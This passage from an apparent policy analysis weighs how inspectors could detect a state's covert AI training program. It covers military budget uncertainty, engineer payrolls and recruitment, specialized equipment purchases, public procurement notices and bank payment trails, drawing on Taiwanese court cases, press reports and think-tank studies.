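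The largest differences come from comparing China with the United States. A dollar's worth of yuan pays for more soldiers and shipyard labor in China than a dollar does in America, so many analysts adjust for prices. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) argues that the $700 billion estimates make this adjustment badly and count off-budget items unevenly. Its own estimate of $471 billion is about 36% of comparable American spending, which implies an American total of about $1.3 trillion. That is far above the Pentagon's budget, so the paper presumably counts items outside that budget for the United States too.

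The $229 billion gap between their figure and the Senate's therefore comes mostly from different ways of counting, and need not include any money that analysts failed to find. The Pentagon's range, which is $72 billion wide, is a better measure of how much outsiders don't know, although it also depends partly on definitions. The Pentagon's report a year earlier gave a range of $330 to $450 billion, so the top of the range also fell by $72 billion between the two reports.

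### How large would a program have to be to stand out?

At $2.2 billion a year, the larger program is about 3% of the Pentagon's $72 billion range. If the state paid for all the chips and construction in a single year, that year's cost would be about $5.9 billion, or 8% of the range. Even with smuggled chips, underground buildings and many scattered sites, the program would cost an average of only about $4.3 billion a year.

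A program would need about 32 times the larger program's budget to fill the $72 billion range. It would have 3.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and would draw 4.8 GW. If a state's military budget is the size of China's, satellites would probably find a program large enough to stand out in the total long before a budget analyst did.

A new covert program would cause too small a jump in a state's total military spending to attract attention. The best argument for watching totals is that if an estimate is wrong by the same amount every year, the error drops out when an analyst compares years. But even an accurate comparison would show little. SIPRI estimates that China's military spending grew by 7.4% in 2025, to $336 billion, an increase of about $23 billion. If that had included the first $2.2 billion for a covert program, growth without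 it would have been 6.7%. A difference of 0.7 percentage points wouldn't prompt an investigation. The comparison would also miss the program if the state paid for it with energy or industry funds, where commercial AI investment would help hide it.

The sums are different in a small state. Suppose a hypothetical state has a national income of $100 billion and spends 2% of it, or $2 billion, on its military. Suppose also that outside estimates of that budget are as uncertain as the Pentagon's for China, with a gap between high and low equal to 31% of the official figure.

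| | China, 2024 | Invented small state |
|---|---|---|
| Official military budget | $232 billion | $2 billion |
| Gap between high and low estimates | $72 billion | $0.62 billion |
| Larger program's yearly cost, as a share of the gap | 3% | 360% |
| Smaller program's yearly cost, as a share of the gap | 0.3% | 35% |
| Program that would fill the gap, in H100-equivalents | 3.2 million | 28,000 |

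Here the larger program would cost more each year than the entire official military budget. It would take 2.2% of national income, more than five times the 0.4% of the American economy that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. A government could not easily find that much without raising taxes, borrowing or cutting other spending, and people would notice. If it also had to import the equipment, its central bank would have to supply about $1.6 billion a year in foreign currency. The smaller program would take about 0.2% of national income, which is still within the uncertainty.

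Some small and middle-sized states have money that never enters the budget. SIPRI thinks Iran's official figures almost certainly understate its military spending, because Iran also pays for missiles and drones with off-budget oil revenue. Inflation there was 42% in 2025, so spending rose in Iranian currency but fell in real terms. An analyst would have to correct for inflation before looking for anything unusual in the published figures. The spending would be even harder to spot in a rich state with a large investment fund, where a few billion dollars could pass for an ordinary investment. Looking for the program in a small state's budget works best when the state is poor and has few sources of cash, but such states are also the least likely to attempt a program this large.

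### Auditors, legislators and leaks

A defender of budget analysis could accept all of this and argue that the useful evidence is in a budget's documents, not its totals. People have to draft, approve and check a budget, and all of them handle documents. An auditor who asks for an invoice can discover a false heading even if the sum is too small to affect any national estimate. The Engel and Snowden cases both support this view. Engel became suspicious because he asked to see what the money had bought, and Snowden's document gave outsiders figures that they had failed to estimate.

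In the American case, people who noticed the spending did not expose the project. The War Department turned Truman's committee away and put Engel off for a year. According to Edmondson, a reporter apparently learned about the $800 million from a congressman, but Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the story never appeared. Wellerstein adds that Truman worked out something of the project's purpose and told a constituent, but that didn't expose it either. Soviet spies had been seeking details since early 1943, according to Groves, while most of Congress knew nothing about the project.

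A state that breaks an AI agreement may have no one like Engel to question its spending. Its auditors may report to the same leaders who ordered the program, and its legislators may not be free to ask questions. A foreign investigator would then depend on an official defecting or leaking, and would have no control over when that happened.

Published budgets can still help investigators test a leaked document, which a forger or rival may have invented. If a leaked page shows $2 billion going through a ministry whose whole published budget is $500 million, either the page is false or the ministry has money from somewhere else. If the figures fit, investigators can compare any contractor or delivery address on the page with supplier and bank records.

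## Could the pay and recruitment of engineers be noticed?

Salaries are a small part of a covert program's cost. The larger program, with 500 researchers and engineers and 200 site workers, would spend $174 million a year on staff, or about $520 million of its $6.7 billion over three years. But every employee has a pay record of some kind, and most have a former employer and colleagues who may notice that they have gone.

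### A small payroll in many pieces

AI companies' reports suggest very different team sizes. DeepSeek credited about 200 people in its report on V3, while Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000. A team of 500 is plausible for a program that mostly follows methods others have worked out.

Pay varies even more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had tried to hire his staff with signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people get such offers, and a state that can assign engineers to a project does not have to match them. In the table, only the average pay of the 500 researchers changes, and the larger program's other costs stay fixed.

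| Average researcher's pay | Yearly payroll, with site workers | Share of three-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $74 million | 3% |
| $300,000 | $174 million | 8% |
| $1,000,000 | $524 million | 20% |

A researcher on $300,000 a year receives $25,000 a month, and a site worker on $120,000 receives $10,000. Over three years the program would make 25,200 such payments. A bank looking for large purchases of AI hardware would ignore all of them, because a single server with eight H200 chips costs 18 times a researcher's monthly pay.

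A state that recruits abroad may have to pay more at the start. In 2019 China began a drive to hire chip experts working in other countries. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), government policy documents promised recruits signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Bonuses of that size for all 500 researchers would cost $210 million to $350 million. That is more than a year's payroll, but at most about 5% of the program's cost.

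### Who can read the records?

An employer normally reports wages to the tax office and pays into a social insurance fund for each worker. The worker's bank records the salary, and if the state helps an engineer buy a home, the land registry records the purchase. The state hiding the program controls most of these records, so foreign investigators can usually read them only if the engineer lives or banks abroad, or if someone leaks them.

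Companies in China file annual reports to a public register, including the number of employees covered by social insurance. Analysts treat a company with large contracts and no insured employees as a possible front company. The count can mislead, because some firms insure their staff through a parent company or an employment agency. Ministries and military units don't file these reports.

Taiwan shows how much a government can learn from insurance records when it is free to read them. Chinese companies need the Taiwanese government's approval to do business there, and some have hidden their ownership to hire chip engineers. Hsinchu District Court's *臺灣新竹地方法院刑事判決 113年度易字第776號*, a criminal judgment from August 2025, concerns a team that designed chips for phone screens. OmniVision, a Chinese-owned chip group, had acquired the team's business from the American company Synaptics and wanted the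 engineers to keep working in Taiwan. It first planned to employ them through a branch of an American company, Fannsee, but the branch failed to get permission to register. OmniVision's finance chief then arranged for the owner of a small equipment-rental firm to rename the firm Cheer Solution and take over the engineers, their office and their equipment.

The rental firm had not insured any employees since 2017. Between April 17 and July 2020 it enrolled 89, of whom 81 came from Synaptics' Taiwanese branch. Seventy-nine of those joined on the first day. An investigator could see from the dates alone that a whole team had changed employers at once.

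According to bank records, Fannsee sent Cheer Solution $20.9 million over almost three years, or about $80,000 a year for each of the 89 employees. Those transfers could easily pass for design fees. A manager at one of OmniVision's Taiwanese subsidiaries handled Cheer Solution's payroll, which was stronger evidence of who controlled the company.

Taiwan's labor insurance bureau supplied its data in September 2020, less than five months after the engineers moved, but investigators did not search the offices until July 2023. The evidence also includes a May 2020 letter from the investment regulator about the Synaptics deal, so the insurance data probably confirmed a suspicion that officials already had.

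In a November 2025 judgment by Qiaotou District Court, *臺灣橋頭地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度簡字第2134號*, pay records were again useful only after the case had begun. A company in Nanjing that made electronic components had recruited engineers from a Taiwanese competitor since 2016. Some worked in China but received part of their pay in Taiwan as "consultants" to a Taiwanese company, which also provided their health insurance. One engineer received yuan in a Chinese bank account and Taiwan dollars in a post office account, although he had no dealings with the company that paid him the Taiwan dollars. Prosecutors matched salary tables with insurance and travel records. The case began because the Nanjing company's general manager turned himself in to investigators in January 2023, about seven years after the recruiting started.

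### How often does Taiwan catch hidden employers?

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* counts 166 investigations since 2020 and at least 36 convictions. Gear Live (2026) explains that the news site Rest of World found public court records for only 36 of the cases, and that all 36 ended in conviction, 33 of them for cases involving research or chip design. Dividing 36 by 166 doesn't give a conviction rate, although TechRadar's *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* describes the convictions as the result of the 166 cases. The figures don't give a detection rate either, because the number of hidden employers that Taiwan has missed is unknown.

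Investigating suspected illegal recruitment takes a lot of people. AFP's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026) reports that more than 300 investigators, or about 18 for each suspected company, searched 64 places and interviewed 114 people in one recent operation. Some suspects are prominent companies. Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* describes an investigation into whether China's largest chipmaker recruited through a Taiwanese subsidiary posing as a Samoan firm.

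All of this took place in Taiwan, where officials can demand insurance files and search offices. Investigators of a covert AI program would have those powers only over recruiting done in their own countries.

### Experts who keep their jobs at home

A state can also pay foreign experts part-time, and they may hide the income from their employer and tax office. In 2021 an American jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal authorities about his part in China's Thousand Talents program, which recruited scientists from abroad. The jury also convicted him of filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. Lieber told the FBI that he had received some of the money in cash, so American banks would have had no record of his receiving it.

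The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, describes a professor who led three projects for China's national science foundation between 2009 and 2019 without permission. Taiwan's education ministry learned of the projects in September 2020, when someone reported him. The ministry asked his university whether he belonged to a Chinese talent program, and the university found no firm evidence. The Control Yuan then searched online and found a résumé on another university's website in which the professor called himself a Changjiang Scholar, a title awarded by China's education ministry.

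A covert program would presumably not disclose its staff's job titles, but experts often have public careers before they join one. A résumé or a list of papers can show where someone used to work even if the new employer is secret.

### The secret chipmaking project in Shenzhen

China's effort to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, is probably the closest recent parallel to the staffing of a covert AI program. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. By early 2025 a team of former ASML engineers in a Shenzhen laboratory had built a working prototype, although it had not yet produced usable chips. Reuters revealed the prototype that December.

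One veteran engineer received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognized former colleagues who were also using false names, and his managers told him to call them by those names. An informer who saw only the staff list would therefore have learned very little.

Reuters learned about the pay from documents and about the laboratory from people. Policy papers showed that China was offering large bonuses to chip experts. A research institute in Changchun had also advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, plus grants of up to 4 million yuan and personal subsidies of 1 million yuan. Anyone who read the advertisement could tell what skills China wanted. Two people with knowledge of the project gave Reuters most of its account of what the recruits had built, and others confirmed parts of it.

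ASML seems not to have detected the project from its engineers' departures. In April 2025, after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. European privacy law limits how far the company can track former employees, and many of the recruits had recently retired, so their leaving would have looked normal. One China watcher quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) suggested that the affair was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

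Some of the trail was public. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, went to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. An analyst who had followed Lin's career could have learned what he was working on from the patents, without access to pay records.

### Staff who never change payroll

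A state can most simply avoid new pay records by borrowing people. Huawei, which coordinates much of the Chinese chip effort, has sent its own employees to sites around the country. If a company keeps paying such staff, their tax and insurance records show no change of employer, and the company's count of insured employees stays the same. A state that borrowed all 500 researchers from companies and universities would have almost no payroll of its own to find.

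The state could also provide housing, meals and schooling instead of part of the engineers' salaries, which would move the cost into ordinary government budgets. Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week. Such arrangements hide spending but make the engineers' absence more obvious to their families and friends.

States differ in how far they can rely on duty. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), expects that top American engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. A government with that labor market would have to pay well or let staff live fairly normal lives, and either would make outsiders more likely to notice. A government that can order engineers to serve, or persuade them that the country needs them, avoids much of this risk.

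### Does a missing expert say more than a salary?

A change of job is better evidence than pay because people outside the state can see it. Papers, patents, conference programs and professional profiles are often public, and former colleagues may live abroad. But people stop publishing for many reasons, such as moving to a company that keeps its research secret.

Suppose analysts follow 5,000 AI researchers in one country, and 8% to 12% of them, or 400 to 600 people, drop out of view in a normal year. If a covert program takes 100 and 10% of the other 4,900 disappear for ordinary reasons, the total is 590, which is still within the normal range. If all 100 came from one institute with 400 researchers, however, about 130 people would vanish from it in a year when the analysts expected 32 to 48. These numbers are invented, but they show why watching particular teams is likely to work better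 than watching a whole profession. The Cheer Solution records were informative for the same reason, since nearly everyone came from one employer.

A careful state would therefore recruit a few people from each of many places, or hire people with no public record. The Shenzhen project uses about 100 recent graduates to take apart and copy machine components. Outsiders would not have had those graduates on a list of experts to watch. A program still needs some experienced people to lead the graduates, and it has fewer of them to choose from.

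If the experienced people live abroad, the state has to find and approach them, and information about either step can leak. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, describe a Guangzhou university's database on overseas Chinese and link it to the Communist Party's search for chip talent. A newsletter on Chinese cyber operations had exposed the database.

Some of the people recruiters approach will also say no. If one in three accepts, a state that wants 100 foreign-based experts must approach 300, and the 200 who decline will know something about the offer but remain outside the state's control. Two people still working at ASML told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been contacting them since at least 2020. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programs are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI development. People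 who turned down a job would be good people to interview, although they may know only which skills the recruiter wanted and how much the job paid.

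## Which purchases besides chips stand out, and where are they recorded?

If a state takes its chips from its own companies and borrows its engineers, the purchases left to find are mostly power and cooling equipment. The larger program would spend about $720 million on electrical work and $495 million on mechanical work, and much of it would go to manufacturers, some of them abroad. An investigator learns most from items that few companies sell and few legitimate customers need, but power stations, factories and hospitals also buy most of what a data center needs.

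### Transformers and switchgear

A transformer changes voltage, and switchgear connects and protects the circuits around it. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models American AI sites and estimates that one with 100,000 H100s has a peak load of about 131 MW. In the paper's gas-powered design, transformers raise the generators' output to 34,500 volts to carry it around the site, then lower it to 480 volts at the data halls. With one small transformer for every 2 MW, the site would need about 65 of them, plus a few large ones.

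Large transformers take years to arrive. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高* (赵), found that Americans waited an average of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites waits of up to four years for high-capacity models. Even the bushings, the insulated fittings that carry the conductors into a transformer's tank, take two years, according to *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026).

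Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, so they know each unit's specifications and destination. The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, so even a rich state's orders can be recorded abroad. A state with its own transformer industry, such as China, can order domestically and have its order filled first.

Transformers and related equipment have a great many innocent buyers. Utilities are replacing old equipment, and factories are switching from fuel to electricity. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, also list solar and wind farms, grid batteries and car chargers as sources of demand. According to Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, data centers could cause as much as two-thirds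 of the expected American shortage. That figure is a share of the shortage, not of purchases, but it does mean that an unexplained order is more likely to be for a data center than it was a few years ago.

Suppliers may be able to tell that equipment is for a data center even if the order form doesn't say so. Yao and Dvorkin estimate that data center transformers contain about four times as much copper as conventional ones of the same capacity, so a manufacturer could probably recognize the type. The equipment maker Hubbell reported that data center purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*), so it presumably sorts its customers by industry.

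### Turbines and generators

A state that wants to stay off the grid can generate its own power with gas turbines, but only a few companies make large ones. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production, and Ansaldo Energia of Italy has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years, depending on the model. In July, GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

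Few companies supply gas turbines, but the program's order would be a small share of their business. The larger program's 150 MW would be 0.13% of GE Vernova's backlog. Siemens Energy booked 15 GW in a single quarter, 100 times what the program needs (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Its executives say that orders are coming from a range of industries besides data centers (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

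The buyer's name can also mislead. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron, an oil company, ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. Until then, the order would have looked like an ordinary purchase by an energy company to anyone reading the manufacturer's order book.

These waits give investigators time to ask questions. They also mean that a state could have ordered its turbines before it signed an agreement, and that a state in a hurry might buy another power source. Newkirk and colleagues cite an estimate of two years to permit and build a solar and battery system. When they include the value of starting earlier, one such design is the cheapest option they model in 85% of American locations. An investigator who tracked only turbine purchases would miss this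 kind of system, but satellite images would probably show that many solar panels.

Diesel generators are a weaker clue than turbines. Hospitals, airports, mines and phone companies all keep them for emergencies, and dealers sell them in standard sizes.

Equipment that smooths power swings, such as fast batteries or supercapacitors, is more specific to AI. During training, thousands of servers speed up and slow down together, and the power each one draws can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds. Steelmakers' arc furnaces also cause swings in power demand, but they are easy to distinguish from data centers.

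Splitting the program across many sites makes most of these purchases less distinctive. Twenty sites of about 7.5 MW each could use the smaller, standard transformers that factories buy, and none would need a large turbine. The chips at each site would still need a fast network.

### Switches and optical transceivers

Network switches pass data between servers, and optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light that travels through glass fiber. AI training needs a great many of both because the chips constantly exchange updates. At the speeds this requires, copper cables work only up to about three meters, so longer links have to be optical.

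A cluster of 100,000 chips would need roughly 3,600 switches, based on a design cited by Teague and colleagues in which 292 switches connect 8,192 chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 0.38 switches per server gives 4,750. Teague and colleagues expect only hundreds of switches in the first layer and dozens in the second, which would require bigger switches. If each chip has one link to the first layer and there are as many links between the layers, the cluster would have 200,000 links and need 200,000 to 400,000 transceivers, depending on how many of the shorter links are copper.

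Among purchases besides chips, the most specialized network switches are the best clue. Nvidia's Quantum-2, for example, is built to connect AI chips and supercomputers, and American export controls cover it. Its legitimate buyers are mostly AI companies, cloud providers and research centers. A weather service might need a few dozen, but an order for several thousand would be hard to explain. A state could instead use Ethernet switches, which stand out less because more companies make them and many more customers buy them. Transceivers are also a weaker clue, since cloud and telephone companies order them in bulk.

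### Cooling, construction and repairs

Chillers, which make cold water for air conditioning, are poor evidence of an AI program because hotels, hospitals, food factories and office towers also use them. Liquid cooling, which brings coolant directly to the server or chip, is much better evidence. Its main users are data centers and supercomputers, and the dense racks that need it are increasingly used for AI. The equipment also has to fit particular servers, so its supplier may learn which chips the customer has.

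Construction contracts are the least distinctive purchase. Teague and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of firms worldwide can do the concrete, steel and air-conditioning work for an ordinary data center. Construction takes roughly two years, and the contractor may believe the building is a warehouse or a laboratory. An electrical subcontractor is harder to fool, because few warehouses need 10 MW.

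Repairs would create purchase records over a longer period. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, the rate Meta recorded during its Llama 3.1 training implies about 47 interruptions a day for the larger program. Not all would require a new part, but technicians would regularly have to clean or replace optical links, and the site would need a steady supply of spares. Each delivery would give investigators another chance to notice the address. A state that stockpiled spares at the start would need fewer deliveries but would have to place a larger first order.

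### Submarine yards and cable ships

An order for underwater data center pods would stand out because hardly anyone buys them. Teague and colleagues assume that each sealed steel pod would hold 2 MW of equipment, so a cluster of 150 to 200 MW would need 75 to 100 pods. Highlander, the only company they found running commercial underwater data centers, had placed two commercial modules off the Chinese island of Hainan by February 2025.

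The submarine yards that could build the hulls are large and well known, and satellites can watch them. Of the roughly 60 ships that lay submarine cable, only the 20 to 30 that can handle power cable are relevant. As commercial ships, they carry transponders that broadcast their position. If a crew switches its transponder off, a radar satellite can still detect the ship.

Teague and colleagues therefore conclude that watching the yards and ships during construction is more effective than searching the sea for a finished site. But a cable laid before the agreement would not raise suspicion, and one laid afterwards might look like a connection to an offshore wind farm. There would also be more yards to watch if several companies began mass-producing pods.

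The bigger difficulty is that a state is unlikely to put the program on the sea floor. Investigators can watch a few dozen ships fairly cheaply, but if they find nothing, they learn only that the program is probably not there.

### How the clues compare

The ranking below is a judgment about how strongly each purchase suggests AI computing, assuming the order is large enough for the program.

| Purchase | Suppliers | Other buyers | Value as a clue to AI |
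|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized AI network switches | Very few | Supercomputing centers | High |
| Liquid cooling for servers | Specialist firms | Other data centers, supercomputers | Fairly high |
| Fast optical transceivers | Specialist firms | Cloud and telephone companies | Medium |
| Large transformers and switchgear | Few for the largest units | Utilities, factories, solar and wind farms | Low, but years early |
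| Large gas turbines | Three leading makers | Utilities, industry | Low, but years early |
| Chillers and diesel generators | Many | Hospitals, hotels, factories | Very low |
| Construction work | Tens of thousands | Almost everyone | Very low |

Submarine hulls would belong in the table only if the site were underwater, and they would then rank first. Even the best clue only suggests that someone is building AI capacity, which many buyers can legally do today. Such building would be more suspicious under an agreement that limited large clusters and listed the permitted ones.

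Purchases that are weak clues on their own become more useful when an investigator can match them to the same site. In an invented example, a country has 5,000 industrial sites. In one year, 500 buy a large transformer, 500 buy large chillers and 100 buy fast network equipment in bulk. If these purchases were unrelated, about one site would make all three by chance (5,000 × 10% × 10% × 2%). If 15 sites did, most would be data centers, and the investigator could check them against the list of declared ones. The method works only if the three records share a buyer or an address, so a state could prevent the match by buying through a different front company each time.

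### Who keeps the records?

For large equipment, the manufacturer's files are usually the most informative. A turbine maker has records of the reservation, deposit and delivery date. A transformer maker also has drawings and test results. Some of these records exist before construction starts, and the manufacturer may keep others for decades because it services the equipment.

Governments can search customs records more easily than sellers' records, but customs records are often less precise. International customs codes give the largest liquid-filled transformers their own category but group switches for AI clusters with home internet routers. Customs data are therefore better for finding transformers, which are the weaker clue. To find the switches, investigators would probably need the manufacturers' sales records, obtained by request or through a reporting requirement. Utilities and local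 planning offices also keep records, but they answer to the state that is hiding the program.

### Searching public tenders

Governments publish many of their tenders and usually name the winners in later notices. The European Union and the United States have central websites for tenders and award notices, while elsewhere an analyst may have to search the sites of individual ministries, military units and universities.

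Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, show how to analyze procurement notices on a large scale, using those the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keyword searches and a language model to pick out the AI-related awards from a much larger collection. They then used language models to extract the bidders, the winner and the price from each notice, and checked a sample by hand. For organizations that had won at least two contracts, they looked up company registrations and websites and credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent.

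The 2,857 awards identified went to 1,560 organizations. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. An investigator watching only the traditional state arms companies would have missed most of these suppliers.

The sums were small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that gave a price. Those notices covered two years of published awards, from translation software to robots, and totaled $535.5 million. The smaller program's chips and buildings cost about as much. The other 767 notices gave no price, so the real total was higher.

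Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals, which invite bids and describe what the buyer wants in more detail than award notices do. Many asked for work within three to six months on a small budget. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, but found surprisingly specific ones for tools to detect American ships or produce deepfakes. They think the Chinese military was specific because it wanted bids from commercial companies it had not worked with before.

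A covert AI program could face the same problem, because managers who need a commercial supplier have to tell someone what they want, though they may not have to say it publicly. McFaul and colleagues note that winning a public contract can lead to others that are open only by invitation or go to a single supplier. An investigator could use the public awards to find out which companies the military trusts, then look for other signs of what those companies are building.

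### Restricted chips in university contracts

The best evidence that tenders can reveal purchases of AI hardware comes from *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. It reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, under contracts dated between July 1, 2025, and January 15, 2026. The average price of about $30,000 a chip looks reasonable for this kind of hardware.

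Buyers often got the chips from small regional resellers, as part of multimillion-dollar contracts covering many products. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives several examples. A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four Nvidia A100s for a "communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract.

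One lot for a medical AI platform at Peking University's health science center combined a Quantum-2 network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server. An analyst searching only for the names of Nvidia's chips could have missed the purchase, which was identifiable from the switch, so it is useful to search for the names of ancillary equipment as well.

The universities kept buying chips after C4ADS published its findings in September. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an October 21 notice on the website of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research for the Chinese military. The university had bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, about $125,000. In November, CNN reported similar purchases by at least six blacklisted universities, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted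 Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school also rented computing power through two seven-month contracts, each for access to a server with eight H200s at about 441,000 yuan. That is roughly $1.55 per chip-hour, near the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume for rentals. Such price checks can help an investigator, because a payment of ten times the market rate might cover something besides the rental.

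These purchases are far too small to show up in satellite images or budget analysis. The 16 rented H200s are about the largest cluster that the strictest draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Tender records can reveal a small breach if the buyer publishes the purchase.

### What buyers leave out

Both CSET studies cover only public documents and miss classified purchases, so a covert program's purchases may not appear in them. McFaul and colleagues also lack a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. Kondi says the 56 chips are almost certainly an undercount, because the search counted only chips named in the available documents and covered only about six months.

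Kondi also argues that finding such cases in public records means the problem extends well beyond them. That is a fair conclusion about chip smuggling, but it offers less hope of catching a covert program through tenders, because the purchases most likely to appear are those the buyer did not think worth hiding. The universities were buying chips that the United States had restricted, and publishing the purchases exposed their suppliers more than themselves. A ministry breaking an agreement that its own government had signed would have a much stronger reason to hide its purchases.

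Such a ministry's purchasing office may still post a notice for switches because its rules require one, without knowing that they are for a secret site. The purchases most likely to leak this way are ordinary ones that look harmless on their own, such as a cooling contract or a transformer for an unnamed military unit. Analysts would have trouble picking these out from thousands of similar notices unless they already had an address or a supplier in mind.

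The state can also cut off public access to procurement notices. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer available online, so researchers can use only saved copies. These can still help identify purchases made before the website closed, but not later ones. If notices disappeared soon after an agreement took effect, that would be a reason to ask questions, although governments restrict military information for many other reasons.

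A published notice may identify only the last seller in the supply chain. Northwestern Polytechnical's notice listed Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology as the seller of its two H200s, but Reuters could not find contact details for the company.

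## How are payments and front companies traced?

Purchase records often end at an obscure reseller. Investigators can then follow the payment through the banks that handled it, or find out who owns and runs the reseller.

### One payment and the banks that handle it

Suppose a ministry wants $10 million of AI servers from an American dealer without appearing as the buyer. It pays a domestic company in local currency, and that company sends the money to a front company in a foreign trading hub. The front company orders the servers and pays the dealer in dollars. Five banks may take part, and each records only its own step.

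| Bank | What its records contain | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's bank | A transfer to a domestic company | The state hiding the program |
| Domestic company's bank | A transfer abroad, with a stated purpose | The same state |
| Front company's bank | Identity papers of owners and directors, money in and out | The trading hub's authorities |
| Correspondent bank in New York | Payer, payee, their banks, amount, date, any payment reference | American authorities |
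| Dealer's bank | The incoming payment and the dealer's account | American authorities |

The front company's bank keeps a dollar account with the correspondent bank in New York, which takes $10 million out of that account and passes it to the dealer's bank. For any transfer of $3,000 or more, American banks must keep a record for five years and send the payer's name, address and account number to the next bank.

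The buyer's bank can send the payment order straight to the seller's bank and move the dollars separately through a correspondent bank in New York. Until late 2009, the message sent with the dollars did not have to name the buyer or the seller, so the correspondent might see only one bank paying another.

Even now, the correspondent bank in this example sees only a trading company paying a server dealer, which is ordinary business. It doesn't see the ministry's transfer, which took place two steps earlier and in another currency. American investigators can try to trace the money back. Since 2021, the Justice Department and the Treasury have been able to subpoena a foreign bank for records of any of its accounts if the bank has a correspondent account in the United States. A bank that refuses can lose that account. But investigators have to know which bank and which customer to ask about.

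### When a bank files a report

American banks must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if they suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is avoiding reporting rules, or that the payment has no apparent lawful purpose. The first alert usually comes from software. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a study for the London defense think tank RUSI, Arnold (2026) explains that older systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging a payment that exceeds a threshold or involves a name on a sanctions list. Newer ones use machine learning to look for patterns that resemble fraud.

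A $10 million payment from a front company would probably cause an alert if the company's earlier payments had averaged $50,000, but probably not if it had been buying servers for two years. When there is an alert, a person at the bank decides whether the payment has an innocent explanation.

A U.S. bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it detects the activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. By then the money has usually moved and the servers may have shipped.

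The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about them. The FBI, customs investigators and export-control agents can search the reports, but FinCEN receives more than four million a year, so they are likely to read a particular one only when they already have a name to search for. They can also ask FinCEN to send a name to thousands of banks, which must check whether they have dealt with that person or company.

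Foreign governments have no right to read these reports. FinCEN belongs to the Egmont Group, a network of more than 170 national agencies that do the same job. Its members may send each other information but don't have to, and the recipient needs the sender's consent before passing it on. Inspectors working for an AI agreement would therefore see only what governments chose to give them.

### Warning signs for restricted chips

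Since 2022, FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, have told banks the warning signs that a buyer is evading those controls. These include a buyer with little or no web presence, goods that don't fit the buyer's line of business, a refusal to say who will use the goods, and payment from a country otherwise unconnected to the sale. In November 2023 they also gave banks a key term to include in reports about such cases, so that export-control agents could find them among millions of others.

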